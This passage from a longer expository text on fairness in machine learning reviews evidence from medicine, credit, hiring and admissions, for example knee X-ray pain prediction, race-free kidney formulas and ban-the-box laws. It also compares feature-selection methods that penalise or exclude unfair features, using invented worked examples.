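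In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network with a strong penalty, accuracy for the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on the training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To allow for this larger drop in small groups, they add C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This adds 0.134 × C for a group of 56 and 0.018 × C for a group of 3,000, so training gives the small group more weight than its loss alone would. But C is another hyperparameter, which the builder has to tune using the same few validation records.

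## Evidence from medicine, credit, hiring and admissions

A researcher with a benchmark dataset can change one setting, retrain the model and compare the results. In hospitals, banks, companies and colleges, several things usually change at once, and people adapt to the new rules. Field studies can therefore show real consequences, such as who gets a kidney or a job interview, but seldom which step in a procedure caused them.

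### Knee X-rays and unexplained pain

Doctors often summarise the arthritis in a knee X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a whole number from 0 to 4. The grade is an engineered feature, based on the kinds of damage its designers considered important when they developed it decades ago in white British populations. If some people's pain comes from damage the grade doesn't count, two knees with the same grade can hurt very differently, and a model given only the grade can't tell them apart.

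Black patients in the US report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade for arthritis severity. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grade misses. Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. Their data covered 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They built the network with data from 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295, 16% of whom were Black.

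They then measured how much of the pain gap between groups remained among people with the same grade or the same prediction from the network. Pain is scored on a 100-point scale.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network score | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
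| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

When Pierson and colleagues sorted the network's predictions into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bins still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, so the grade's coarseness wasn't the problem. The two measures put a knee in the same bin only 49% of the time. The network's predictions were also just as strongly related to pain after the researchers accounted for 19 standard X-ray measurements, which means the network hadn't simply found better weights for damage that radiologists already record.

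This differs from the example of finance and mathematics students, where a feature's meaning changed between groups. Pierson and colleagues found no statistically significant interaction between group and severity score. Patients with the same score had about the same pain in every group, but Black patients more often had knees whose severity the grade understates. A pooled model can therefore correct much of the problem without using race, if it receives the image instead of the grade.

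The choice of training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much on average. So part of the improvement came from replacing the grade with the image and training on pain, and part came from including Black patients. Few field studies can separate these steps as clearly, but Pierson and colleagues had the original images and could retrain the model.

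A network can also predict pain from clues that have nothing to do with knee damage. Dartmouth Health, a New England hospital system, describes an experiment on the same collection of X-rays in which networks "predicted" who avoided beer or refried beans. Their AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (0.5 is no better than chance). Another network identified with over 95% accuracy which clinic had taken an X-ray, and the clinics' patients differed in demographics and outcomes.

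Pierson and colleagues had checked for such shortcuts by training the network on four of the five clinics and testing it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average it explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Clues peculiar to one clinic can't account for that, although clues common to all five might. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately, so it wasn't just detecting race. But the researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee it used, and it accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained. The UNC School of Medicine points to psychological and social causes, including stress from racism.

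The grade may affect who gets surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to people with severe pain and severe damage. When they replaced the grade with the network's score and classified the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation doesn't show whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

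More recent hospital records fit this account but don't test it. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients of a US health system into three groups by age, pain, X-ray grade and other illnesses. In one group, pain averaged 8.1 out of 10 but X-ray grade averaged only 2.5, and 54% of the patients were Black. In another, pain averaged 4.0 and grade 2.9, and 29% were Black. After adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race, the high-pain group had knee replacements at a rate 27% lower than the high-grade group.

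Across all patients, an increase of about one grade doubled the rate of surgery, while higher pain scores made little difference. We would expect this if surgeons rely on the grade. But the records contained no information on insurance, income, distance from a surgeon or patients' own preferences, any of which could also prevent patients in pain from having surgery. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues had only the grade, not a new reading of the images, so they couldn't check whether the grade had missed damage in these patients.

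### Removing race from a kidney formula

In the knee study, a feature left out information that some patients needed, whereas the dispute over kidney tests was about including race in the formula. Doctors seldom measure kidney function directly, because it is complicated and expensive. They estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the standard US formulas also raised the estimate for Black patients. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, put the increase at 8% to 21%, depending on the formula. They call the original justification, that Black people have more muscle on average, a misconception with no evidence behind it.

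The increase matters most near a cutoff. US patients can start building up time on the transplant waiting list when their estimate falls to 20 or they start dialysis. A 16% increase raises an estimate of 18 without the race term to 20.9, so the patient doesn't yet qualify. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when the estimate left out race.

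Lower estimates of kidney function are more accurate only if the higher ones were wrong. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined studies that had compared the formulas with direct measurements. Creatinine formulas with a race term tended to overestimate Black patients' kidney function, but deleting the term from a formula fitted with it could make the estimates too low. In one study of potential kidney donors, deleting it made the estimates for Black people 12.3 units too low on average. That study included only 37 Black people, and the 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 20.1.

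In 2021, US kidney specialists adopted a formula whose developers had refitted all the other coefficients without race, rather than simply deleting the race term. The refitted coefficients are still a single compromise for everyone. In a formula that combined creatinine with a second blood marker, cystatin C, leaving race out of the fit reduced the error for Black patients but led to overestimates of kidney function in others. Formulas based on cystatin C alone, which have no race term, did best. On average, their estimates were 0.5 units too high for Black patients and 0.1 units too low for others. Using a better feature improved accuracy more than either keeping or removing race, although the results varied widely between studies.

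The effects on transplants came from two policies. According to SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients, the national transplant network banned race-based formulas on July 27, 2022. From January 5, 2023, it required transplant centres to backdate the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formulas had delayed. Two years after the ban, the network reported a slight rise in Black candidates' share of new registrations (OPTN, 2024).

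The clearest evidence concerns the backdating. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. When the policy began, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The change among all other candidates was 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month.

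A general change in transplant practice probably doesn't explain the sudden rise, because it occurred in only one group. The later decline was the same in both groups and probably has another cause. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* (2026), the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella describes the policy as repaying a historical debt. Once patients have their time back, they get no further boost, and the remaining barriers are mostly financial and social ones that keep people from getting on the list.

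Garimella also emphasises that other groups did not lose transplants. The figures are consistent with this, but a small loss would be hard to detect. If every additional kidney for Black candidates had come from other candidates, who are more than twice as numerous, those others would have lost about 2.4 transplants per 1,000 listings. Restoring some people's places on the waiting list must move others down, even if the total number of transplants later rises.

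Many eligible patients also received no extra time. At one large Chicago centre, Obayemi and colleagues identified 274 Black candidates who might have been due extra time. Of these, 109 received it, and 104 did not because the centre had no suitable laboratory record from before they started dialysis. Other single centres had success rates of 26% and 54%. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the following year, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The correction depended on old test results, and missing records can leave out the patients who had the least early care.

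A lower estimate of kidney function can also be a disadvantage. It can make a healthy person seem unfit to donate a kidney, and Bellini, Nozdrin and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Race From eGFR Calculations*, called for the change to be reappraised because it might affect transplants from living donors. Doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses, and *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* lists dosing among the concerns raised before the new formula was adopted. A lower estimate could help a Black patient get onto the transplant waiting list but also lead a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a medicine.

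Lung tests involve a similar trade-off. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to formulas without race raised the number of Black people classified as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%. That classification could help people get treatment or disability benefits, but *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* notes that test results can also affect jobs and insurance.

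### Thin credit files

A lender's score can be equally well calibrated for two groups but much less useful for one of them. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that widely used US credit scores are noisier indicators of default for minority and low-income applicants. It attributed most of the difference to the information in their credit files, which often contain few accounts or a short history. The fit of the scoring model, including its inability to use protected traits, mattered much less.

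An invented example shows how thin credit files affect who gets approved. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom would repay. Everyone in the first group has a file long enough to be informative, which looks clean for 90% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones. In the second group, half the applicants have files like these and half have files too short to be informative, so the lender can only estimate the latter's chance of repaying as the average, 80%. The table shows the results when the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above a cutoff.

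| Cutoff | Outcome | All files informative | Half of files too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Good borrowers approved | 90% | 45% |
| 85% | Bad borrowers approved | 10% | 5% |
| 75% | Good borrowers approved | 90% | 95% |
| 75% | Bad borrowers approved | 10% | 55% |

With the stricter cutoff, the lender rejects more than half of the applicants with thin files who would repay, and with the looser one it lends to more than half of those who would default. Every score is right on average, and changing the penalty, tree depth or interaction terms would not help, because the 500 people with thin files look identical in the data.

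A badly chosen model would need a different remedy. If the files contained a good signal for the second group but the pooled model gave it too little weight, a separate model for that group would improve predictions for new applicants. If a separate model doesn't improve them, the data are more likely to be the cause, although a small group may also have too few records for its own model to learn much.

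Rent payments or bank-account records could improve the data if they are informative about people who have never had a loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that giving disadvantaged groups equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals. This estimate comes from an economic model of lending, not from a lender that tried it. Lenders also see repayment only when someone grants a loan, so the records contain the least information about people whom every lender rejects. Those people then have little chance to build a longer credit history.

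Errors of fit also occur in lending, as Coots and colleagues found in data from an online platform. Adding race and gender to a model can correct its average errors for each group, but it won't make a credit file with little in it more informative about the individual.

### Hiding criminal records from employers

Ban-the-box laws keep questions about criminal records off job applications, deliberately removing a feature that disadvantages Black men, who are more likely to have a record. More than 20 states and over 100 cities and counties had passed such laws by the time Agan and Starr published their first results in 2016, according to the University of Michigan's *'Ban the Box' leads to increase in employer racial discrimination*.

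For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to real employers, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Because they invented the applicants, they could make Black and white candidates equally qualified, which isn't possible with real applicants. Where employers asked about criminal records, applicants without one were 63% more likely to get a callback. Among employers that removed the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

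Their explanation is that employers who could no longer see records guessed from race, and guessed badly. The published figures allow a rough check. Suppose an employer sets each group's callback rate by averaging its rates for people with and without records, weighted by the share of the group it believes has one. For the gap to widen from 7% to 43%, the employer would have to believe that about 65% of Black applicants had records, even if it thought no white applicant did. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem about simpler models doesn't cover such errors, because it assumes that the decision-maker knows each group's true average.

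The experiment covered only young men and measured callbacks, not jobs, and an employer may still run a background check after the interview. The researchers controlled the applications but not the laws, so other changes in the same period could have affected employers, although it is hard to think of one that would widen the racial gap so much just when employers dropped the question.

Findings on actual employment are mixed. Economist Jennifer Doleac found that Black and Hispanic men without college degrees were less likely to have a job after the laws than before, according to the Washington Examiner. Shoag and Veuger concluded that the laws helped low-skilled Black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions. These studies compare places that passed the laws at different times, and places that pass them may differ in other ways, such as their local job markets.

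The conflicting results could both be partly right. A Black applicant with a record may benefit when the employer can't see it, while one without a record loses the chance to show that. The net effect on Black employment depends on how many applicants are in each group and on whether employers later reject those with records anyway. Comparing callbacks for otherwise identical applicants shows discrimination more clearly, but employment figures are closer to what the laws were meant to improve.

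In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Agan and Starr concluded that the laws are counterproductive for reducing racial disparity if used alone. They suggested combining the laws with stronger enforcement of discrimination law, or with larger tax credits for hiring people with records. Stronger enforcement would target employers' use of race as a substitute for the hidden criminal record, while tax credits would reduce their reason for seeking a substitute.

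### Test scores that applicants withhold

Ban-the-box laws hide a feature from every employer they cover. Under a test-optional policy, each college applicant decides whether to reveal a test score, and some decide wrongly. Dartmouth College made scores optional in 2020 because of the pandemic. While they were optional, 46% of applicants asked the college not to consider their scores, according to BestColleges' *Is Test-Optional College Admissions a DEI Policy?*. The college could see many of these scores after making its decisions, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study the missing information.

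Four Dartmouth professors estimated in a 2024 memo, quoted in Barrington Hills Observer's *A Top College Reinstates the SAT and We Commend Them* (2024), that hundreds of less-advantaged applicants with SAT scores around 1,400 out of 1,600 should have submitted their scores but didn't. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) found in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* that high-achieving disadvantaged applicants had a 10.2% chance of admission if they reported their scores and a 2.9% chance if they did not. For high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college, reporting scores multiplied the chance of admission by 2.4.

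Dartmouth's admissions officers judge a test score in light of the applicant's background, so a 1,400 from a struggling school can count as strong evidence of ability even if it is below the college's average. Applicants seem to make the mistake of comparing their scores only with that average, which leaves out the interaction between score and background. Research on people who applied to several colleges found that the same applicant was more likely to withhold a score from a college where it was relatively low. Withholding is therefore most common when a score looks weak against the college's average, even though some disadvantaged applicants would have benefited from submitting such a score.

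It is less certain that reporting scores caused the whole difference between 2.9% and 10.2%, because applicants who sent their scores may also have had better advice or stronger essays. NBER's *Test-Optional Policies and Disadvantaged Students* reports that the study also compared 2021 and 2022 with 2017 and 2018, when Dartmouth required scores. That comparison helps, but the pandemic changed other things besides the testing rule. The gain to one applicant also can't be multiplied across all of them, because the number of places is limited. At the reported rates, if 100 more disadvantaged applicants submitted high scores, about seven more of them would be admitted, but this would make admission harder for others, including some disadvantaged applicants with lower scores.

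The Dartmouth results also may not apply to other colleges, as Econofact's *Fact Check* (2024) points out. Disadvantaged applicants would have more reason to withhold a 1,400 from a college that compared every score with the same standard. FairTest, which campaigns against standardised testing, objects that all the data come from Dartmouth and says that many elite colleges have found qualified minority and low-income students through test-optional admissions. The National Test Prep Association's *Response to FairTest's Critique* defends the study, though the association's members have a stake in testing.

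Both sides could be right about different effects. An optional policy may encourage applications from people who would otherwise have ruled themselves out, while lowering the chances of applicants who mistakenly withhold a good score. Comparing admission rates among applicants captures only the second effect. A full comparison would have to measure how many disadvantaged students enrol under each policy and how they do once they arrive.

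KQED reported that Dartmouth has gone back to requiring test scores, starting with the class that graduates in 2029. This prevents applicants from withholding a useful score, but it may deter some from applying. A college could instead keep scores optional and tell applicants how it would read them, such as by publishing the typical scores of admitted students from similar schools. If more disadvantaged applicants then sent their scores and were admitted, much of the harm at Dartmouth would have come from poor information about the policy rather than from making scores optional.

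## Selection methods that penalise or exclude unfair features

Ban-the-box laws hide a feature that lawmakers chose. Researchers have designed procedures that use surveys, penalties or statistical tests to decide which of many features to exclude. These procedures mostly address the complaint that a model uses a suspect feature. How they measure unfairness largely determines whether they also help a group whose useful pattern is missing from the model, and some of them make that problem worse.

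### Asking people which features are fair

Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of two datasets, 200 workers judged every feature. The COMPAS dataset had nine features for predicting reoffending, and a dataset of New York police stops had 30 for predicting whether a person was carrying an illegal weapon.

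The workers answered three questions about each feature. Is it fair to use? Is it fair if it makes the prediction more accurate? Is it fair if it makes the model wrongly label people in one group as high-risk more often than people in another? The researchers deliberately left "fair" undefined.

In COMPAS, respondents were most willing to accept using the current charge and the number of prior offences, less willing to accept the juvenile record, and least willing to accept age, sex and race. The order was the same for all three questions, but acceptance fell sharply when a feature widened the disparity between groups. Very conservative respondents were more accepting than very liberal ones, but answers differed little by race or gender of the respondent.

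Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then defined a model's process fairness as the share of respondents who accept every feature it uses. If 80% accept each of five features and objections to different features are unrelated, only about 33% accept all five. Adding a feature can never raise this score, so in practice the score works like a sparsity penalty and likewise disadvantages features that matter only to a small group.

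The team trained a logistic regression on each of the 512 possible subsets of the COMPAS features. Accuracy ranged from roughly 54% to 68%. If every respondent has to accept every feature, no features remain and the model makes the same prediction for everyone. Relaxing that requirement let in the number of prior offences, which raised accuracy sharply, and then details of the charge, which added little. Age brought the next large gain, but including it meant accepting a model that 55% of respondents considered at least partly unfair. The trade-off between accuracy and perceived fairness was even clearer in the police data.

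Models with high process fairness also had small gaps in false positive and false negative rates between white and non-white people. Part of this agreement is automatic, because a model with no features has no gaps. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute the agreement to the low correlation between the accepted features and race, and warn that it may not hold in other datasets. The survey also can't reveal a lost subgroup pattern. Respondents judged each feature for the population as a whole, so they couldn't know whether a feature they disliked was the one that predicted well for a minority.

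Few researchers have built on this approach. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that there are few methods for making the decision process itself fair. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026) reports that researchers routinely measure a feature's influence on performance but rarely its influence on bias.

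### A proxy that predicts best for the minority

An invented example shows how excluding a suspect feature can harm the group it seems to protect. Suppose a lender has 900 majority applicants, 60% of whom would repay, and 100 minority applicants, 40% of whom would. The lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, and has two features:

- In the majority, 90% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones have a clean credit file. In the minority, 60% of both have one, so the file carries no information about them.
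- Everyone in the minority belongs to a community savings club, and nobody in the majority does. The club's records show regular payments for 90% of the minority's good borrowers and 10% of its bad ones.

The club record is therefore a perfect proxy for group membership and the only useful feature for the minority. Each pair in the table lists the majority first, and the gaps are in percentage points.

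| Features used | Approved | Wrong | Good borrowers approved | Selection-rate gap | Error gap | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit file and club record | 58% / 42% | 10% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit file only | 58% / 60% | 10% / 52% | 90% / 60% | 2 | 42 | 30 |

Excluding the club record nearly closes the selection-rate gap but creates a 42-point gap in error rates. The lender rejects 16 of the 40 minority applicants who would repay, up from 4, and lends to 36 of the 60 who would default, up from 6. Overall error rises only from 10.0% to 14.2% because the minority is small.

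The lender might still have a good reason to exclude the record. The law might forbid using such a close proxy for group membership, or the recorded defaults might be distorted (label bias). But the gap in selection rates alone does not show that either reason applies.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfairness

Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, change how a selection procedure values each new feature. Instead of maximising accuracy, the procedure maximises

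accuracy − weight × unfairness

The builder sets the weight and chooses the measure of unfairness. Belitz and colleagues tried five weights between 0 and 4, six measures of unfairness and three types of classifier on three public datasets and one simulated one. They measured accuracy by AUC. In most combinations, a higher weight reduced unfairness and made the procedure less likely to select sensitive or unfair features. Accuracy also fell, generally in proportion. Where unfairness was already low, the weight affected neither unfairness nor accuracy.

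In the savings-club example, whether this procedure helps the minority depends on the measure chosen. The next table uses a weight of 1 and, for simplicity, measures accuracy as the share of correct decisions.

| Features used | Score with a penalty on the selection-rate gap | Score with a penalty on the EOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (approve everyone) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Club record only | 0.05 | 0.53 |
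| Credit file only | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.90 |

With a penalty on the selection-rate gap, the credit file alone scores highest, so the procedure discards the minority's only useful feature. The two features together score clearly highest when the penalty is on the EOD instead, but a search that adds one feature at a time could miss this combination because neither feature alone beats the starting score of 0.58. Backward elimination would start with both features and keep them. Protecting the minority's predictions therefore depends on the search method as well as the fairness measure.

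Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, score features before fitting any model. Their scores use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The method has three steps:

1. For each set of features, calculate an accuracy coefficient. This is the information about the outcome that would be lost by removing the set, given the sensitive attribute and all the other features.
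2. Calculate a discrimination coefficient for the same set by multiplying three quantities. These are the information about the outcome that the set shares with the sensitive attribute, the information the set carries about that attribute, and the information it carries about the attribute among people with the same outcome.
3. Convert both coefficients into scores for single features, using Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to a coefficient, over every order in which the builder could add the features.

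The last step matters when features overlap. If two features are exact copies, removing either one loses no information, so each has an accuracy coefficient of zero by itself. Shapley values instead split the pair's joint contribution equally between them.

A feature's final score is its accuracy value minus alpha times its discrimination value, and the model builder chooses alpha. The table gives both values for each feature, based on 5,334 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the alpha at which each feature's score falls to zero.

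| Feature | Accuracy value (× 100) | Discrimination value (× 1,000,000) | Alpha at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior offences | 3.61 | 5.05 | 7,200 |
| Length of stay in jail | 1.83 | 2.31 | 7,900 |
| Age | 1.79 | 6.09 | 2,900 |
| Gender | 0.42 | 1.68 | 2,500 |
| Charge degree | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1,200 |

The product of three small quantities is very small, so an alpha of 1 or even 100 would hardly affect the scores. As alpha rises, charge degree is the first feature to get a negative score, although it is the least discriminatory of the five, because it is also the least useful. The number of prior offences is the most useful feature and the second most discriminatory, but Grgić-Hlača's respondents considered it one of the fairest to use. Chang and colleagues' concern about distorted police records applies here too.

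Khodadadian and colleagues checked the scores by training a neural network without each feature in turn. Removing age or prior offences reduced bias the most, as the discrimination values predicted. But they measured bias as the difference between the predictions for Black and white defendants, whether or not the predictions were correct. Removing the savings-club record would also reduce bias by this measure.

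The accuracy coefficient is better suited to small groups than a pooled correlation, because it measures information within each group before averaging, so opposite effects can't cancel. But the average still weights each group by its size. In the lending example, the club record's accuracy value is only a ninth of the credit file's, even though the record is as informative for the minority as the file is for the majority. The club record also has the highest possible discrimination value, because it reveals group membership perfectly.

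The discrimination coefficient can also miss a lost pattern. If two groups have the same outcome rate, the sensitive attribute carries no information about the outcome, so the coefficient is zero for every feature. The finance feature in the earlier student example would have a coefficient of zero even though it fails the minority.

A more recent method selects features by trial and error instead of a fixed formula. In *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, Khadka and Paudel (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns which actions earn the highest reward, to add or remove one feature at a time. Its reward is the model's AUC, plus bonuses for preferred financial features such as income, minus penalties for selecting sensitive features or features linked to them, and for selecting fewer than 8 or more than 20 features.

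Khadka and Paudel used loan data with 158 features and treated age, gender and marital status as sensitive. The features the agent chose gave a higher AUC and a lower "bias score" than ordinary logistic regression and random forests. The bias score is the sum of the penalties for the features a model uses, such as 8 for age and 2 for education if it is fairly closely linked to age. Training had already discouraged the agent from choosing features with these penalties, and a model with few features will usually have a low score. The paper reports no error rates or approval rates for any group of people, so it doesn't establish that the resulting model is fairer.

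The features it selected include a rating of the client's region and whether the client lives and works in different cities. Evolv had dropped distance from work because it was a proxy for race. Khadka and Paudel's bias score would not detect a proxy for race, because race isn't on their list of sensitive features.

### Testing for new paths from the sensitive attribute

Penalties let a builder trade some unfairness for accuracy. Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, instead admit or reject each feature according to a test. The builder begins by labelling some features admissible, meaning that the sensitive attribute may influence decisions through them. In a loan application, for example, these might include the type and length of loan the applicant wants. The procedure, called SeqSel, then sorts the other features:

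1. It admits a feature that is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, either across everyone or among people with the same values of some admissible features.
2. From the remaining features, it admits any that add no information about the outcome beyond the admissible features and those admitted in the first step.
3. It rejects everything else.

The rejected features are the ones that carry extra information about both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. An informative proxy such as the savings-club record is therefore rejected by design, however much it helps the minority. The builder can keep it only by labelling it admissible before testing.

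Features admitted in the second step may still carry information about the sensitive attribute. Galhotra and colleagues prove that these features do no harm in a model that makes the best possible use of the data, because they would not affect its predictions. But in the experiments, some of them did affect predictions, so the guarantee doesn't fully cover the trained models.

Testing thousands of features separately, as SeqSel does, is slow and produces false alarms. A faster version, GrpSel, tests many features together. If the set passes, GrpSel admits every feature in it. Otherwise, it splits the set in half and tests each half. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features, while GrpSel wrongly dropped fewer than five.

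The next table shows how much information the sensitive attribute shares with the recorded outcome and with the model's predictions, among people with the same admissible features. Zero means the attribute adds no information beyond those features. The team predicted hospital visits from MEPS, a US survey of medical spending.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Shared with the outcome | Shared with the predictions | Tests needed by SeqSel | Tests needed by GrpSel |
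|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, arthritis admissible | Race | 0.015 | 0.000 | 343 | 247 |
| MEPS, arthritis and mental health admissible | Race | 0.014 | 0.000 | 420 | 390 |
| German Credit | Age | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.010 | 0.000 | 257 | 83 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.030 | 0.010 | 125 | 23 |

The models were slightly less accurate than those that used every feature, but they had smaller gaps in error rates. Models that used only the admissible features were also fair by these measures, but they lost considerably more accuracy.

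These results depend heavily on which features the builder labels admissible. For COMPAS, Galhotra and colleagues labelled age, prior convictions and charge severity admissible. Khodadadian and colleagues found age and prior offences to be the two most discriminatory features in the same data. The zero in the table therefore means only that race had no influence beyond that of the admissible features. Differences between racial groups remained, which Galhotra and colleagues attribute to the correlation between race and an admissible feature.

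Small groups cause a further problem because the procedure admits a feature whenever a test finds no clear evidence of dependence. If few records come from a minority, the test may not detect that a feature is a proxy for membership of that group. It may also not detect that the feature predicts the minority's outcomes, in which case the second step admits the feature as apparently useless. A minority's pattern could therefore remain available to the model, but only because the data were too sparse for the test to work as intended.

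### Rebuilding suspect features

A builder can also try to extract the useful part of a suspect feature. Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan (2021), in *Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness*, built a system called FairExp to search for such parts automatically:

1. It creates thousands of candidate features by adding, multiplying, binning or averaging the original ones.
2. Starting with the simplest candidates, it keeps each one that improves the F1 score.
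3. It then removes features one at a time if doing so improves fairness.
4. From the best combinations it has found, it picks the one with the highest weighted average of F1 and fairness. By default the two have equal weight.

The fairness measure compares the odds of a positive prediction between groups, among people with the same admissible features. A score of 100 means the odds are equal. Each pair in the next table gives the F1 score, then the fairness score, both out of 100.

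| Dataset | All features | Sensitive and inadmissible features dropped | FairExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 68 / 22 | 61 / 87 | 64 / 81 |
| COMPAS | 66 / 52 | 66 / 89 | 67 / 91 |
| German Credit | 78 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 81 / 100 |

On the Adult dataset, FairExp seems to recover almost half of the F1 score lost by dropping sex and marital status. But its fairness score had a standard deviation of 29 points between test samples, and in two other experiments in the paper its F1 scores were only 60 and 62, about the same as those from dropping the features. The search also took about 45 hours, compared with 9 seconds.

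The German Credit result is less impressive than it looks, because approving every applicant in that dataset would give an F1 score of about 82 and a perfect fairness score.

Some of the constructed features also don't measure what their names suggest. One gives each person the proportion of divorced people among those with the same capital loss. It depends only on the person's capital loss, so it contains nothing about their own marital status. Another measures how much local-government employment varies among people with the same marital status. It assigns each marital status its own number, so it re-encodes the feature the builder wanted to exclude.

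The second feature has nearly the same average for men and women, which limits how well a linear model can use it to separate them, but a decision tree could recover most of the original categories. In Salazar and colleagues' tests on Adult, the fairness score was 91 with logistic regression but 64 with gradient boosting, which combines many trees. They suggest the score is lower because gradient boosting selects features for accuracy as it trains. Recovering marital status from the new encoding could also lower the score.

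In the savings-club example, a builder could combine the two records into one feature that shows whether a person has a good payment history, taken from the club record where one exists and from the other record otherwise. The model would make the same decisions as with both features, with a 10% error rate in each group. The combined feature would no longer reveal membership directly, which answers an objection to using the proxy openly. The selection-rate gap would still be 16 points, so a search that penalised that gap could reject the combined feature too.

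Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, transform the features differently, for use when there are many features and the sensitive attribute is not recorded. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from features that differ between groups. They then subtract from every feature the part that these probabilities predict, and select variables from what remains. For numerical outcomes, the model builder limits how much of the variation in predictions the estimated groups may explain.

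Their formulas show how much this increases error on average, and a worked example shows whose predictions get worse. Suppose the outcome equals a feature x plus noise with a variance of 1. Within each group, x also has a variance of 1, but its average is 0 in the majority and 2 in a 10% minority. Assume for now that the builder knows everyone's group. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Treatment of x | Majority's error | Minority's error | Average error | Difference in average prediction |
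|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as recorded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Group averages subtracted | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 | 0 |
| Dropped | 2.04 | 5.24 | 2.36 | 0 |

Subtracting the group averages is better for both groups than dropping x, because the model can still distinguish between members of the same group. But compared with using x as recorded, nearly all the extra error falls on the minority. Here x has the same effect on everyone, so there was no subgroup pattern to lose. The method created an error gap by removing a real difference between the groups. If the difference in x came from faulty records instead, removing it could make predictions more accurate. Lin and Booth's limit allows a compromise. The groups here explain about 26% of the variation in the unadjusted predictions, so a limit of 10% would remove only part of the difference.

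Lin and Booth report that the method substantially reduced disparities on datasets including Adult and COMPAS, with a modest loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that selecting a small set of features can create or widen disparities if those features carry information about group membership.

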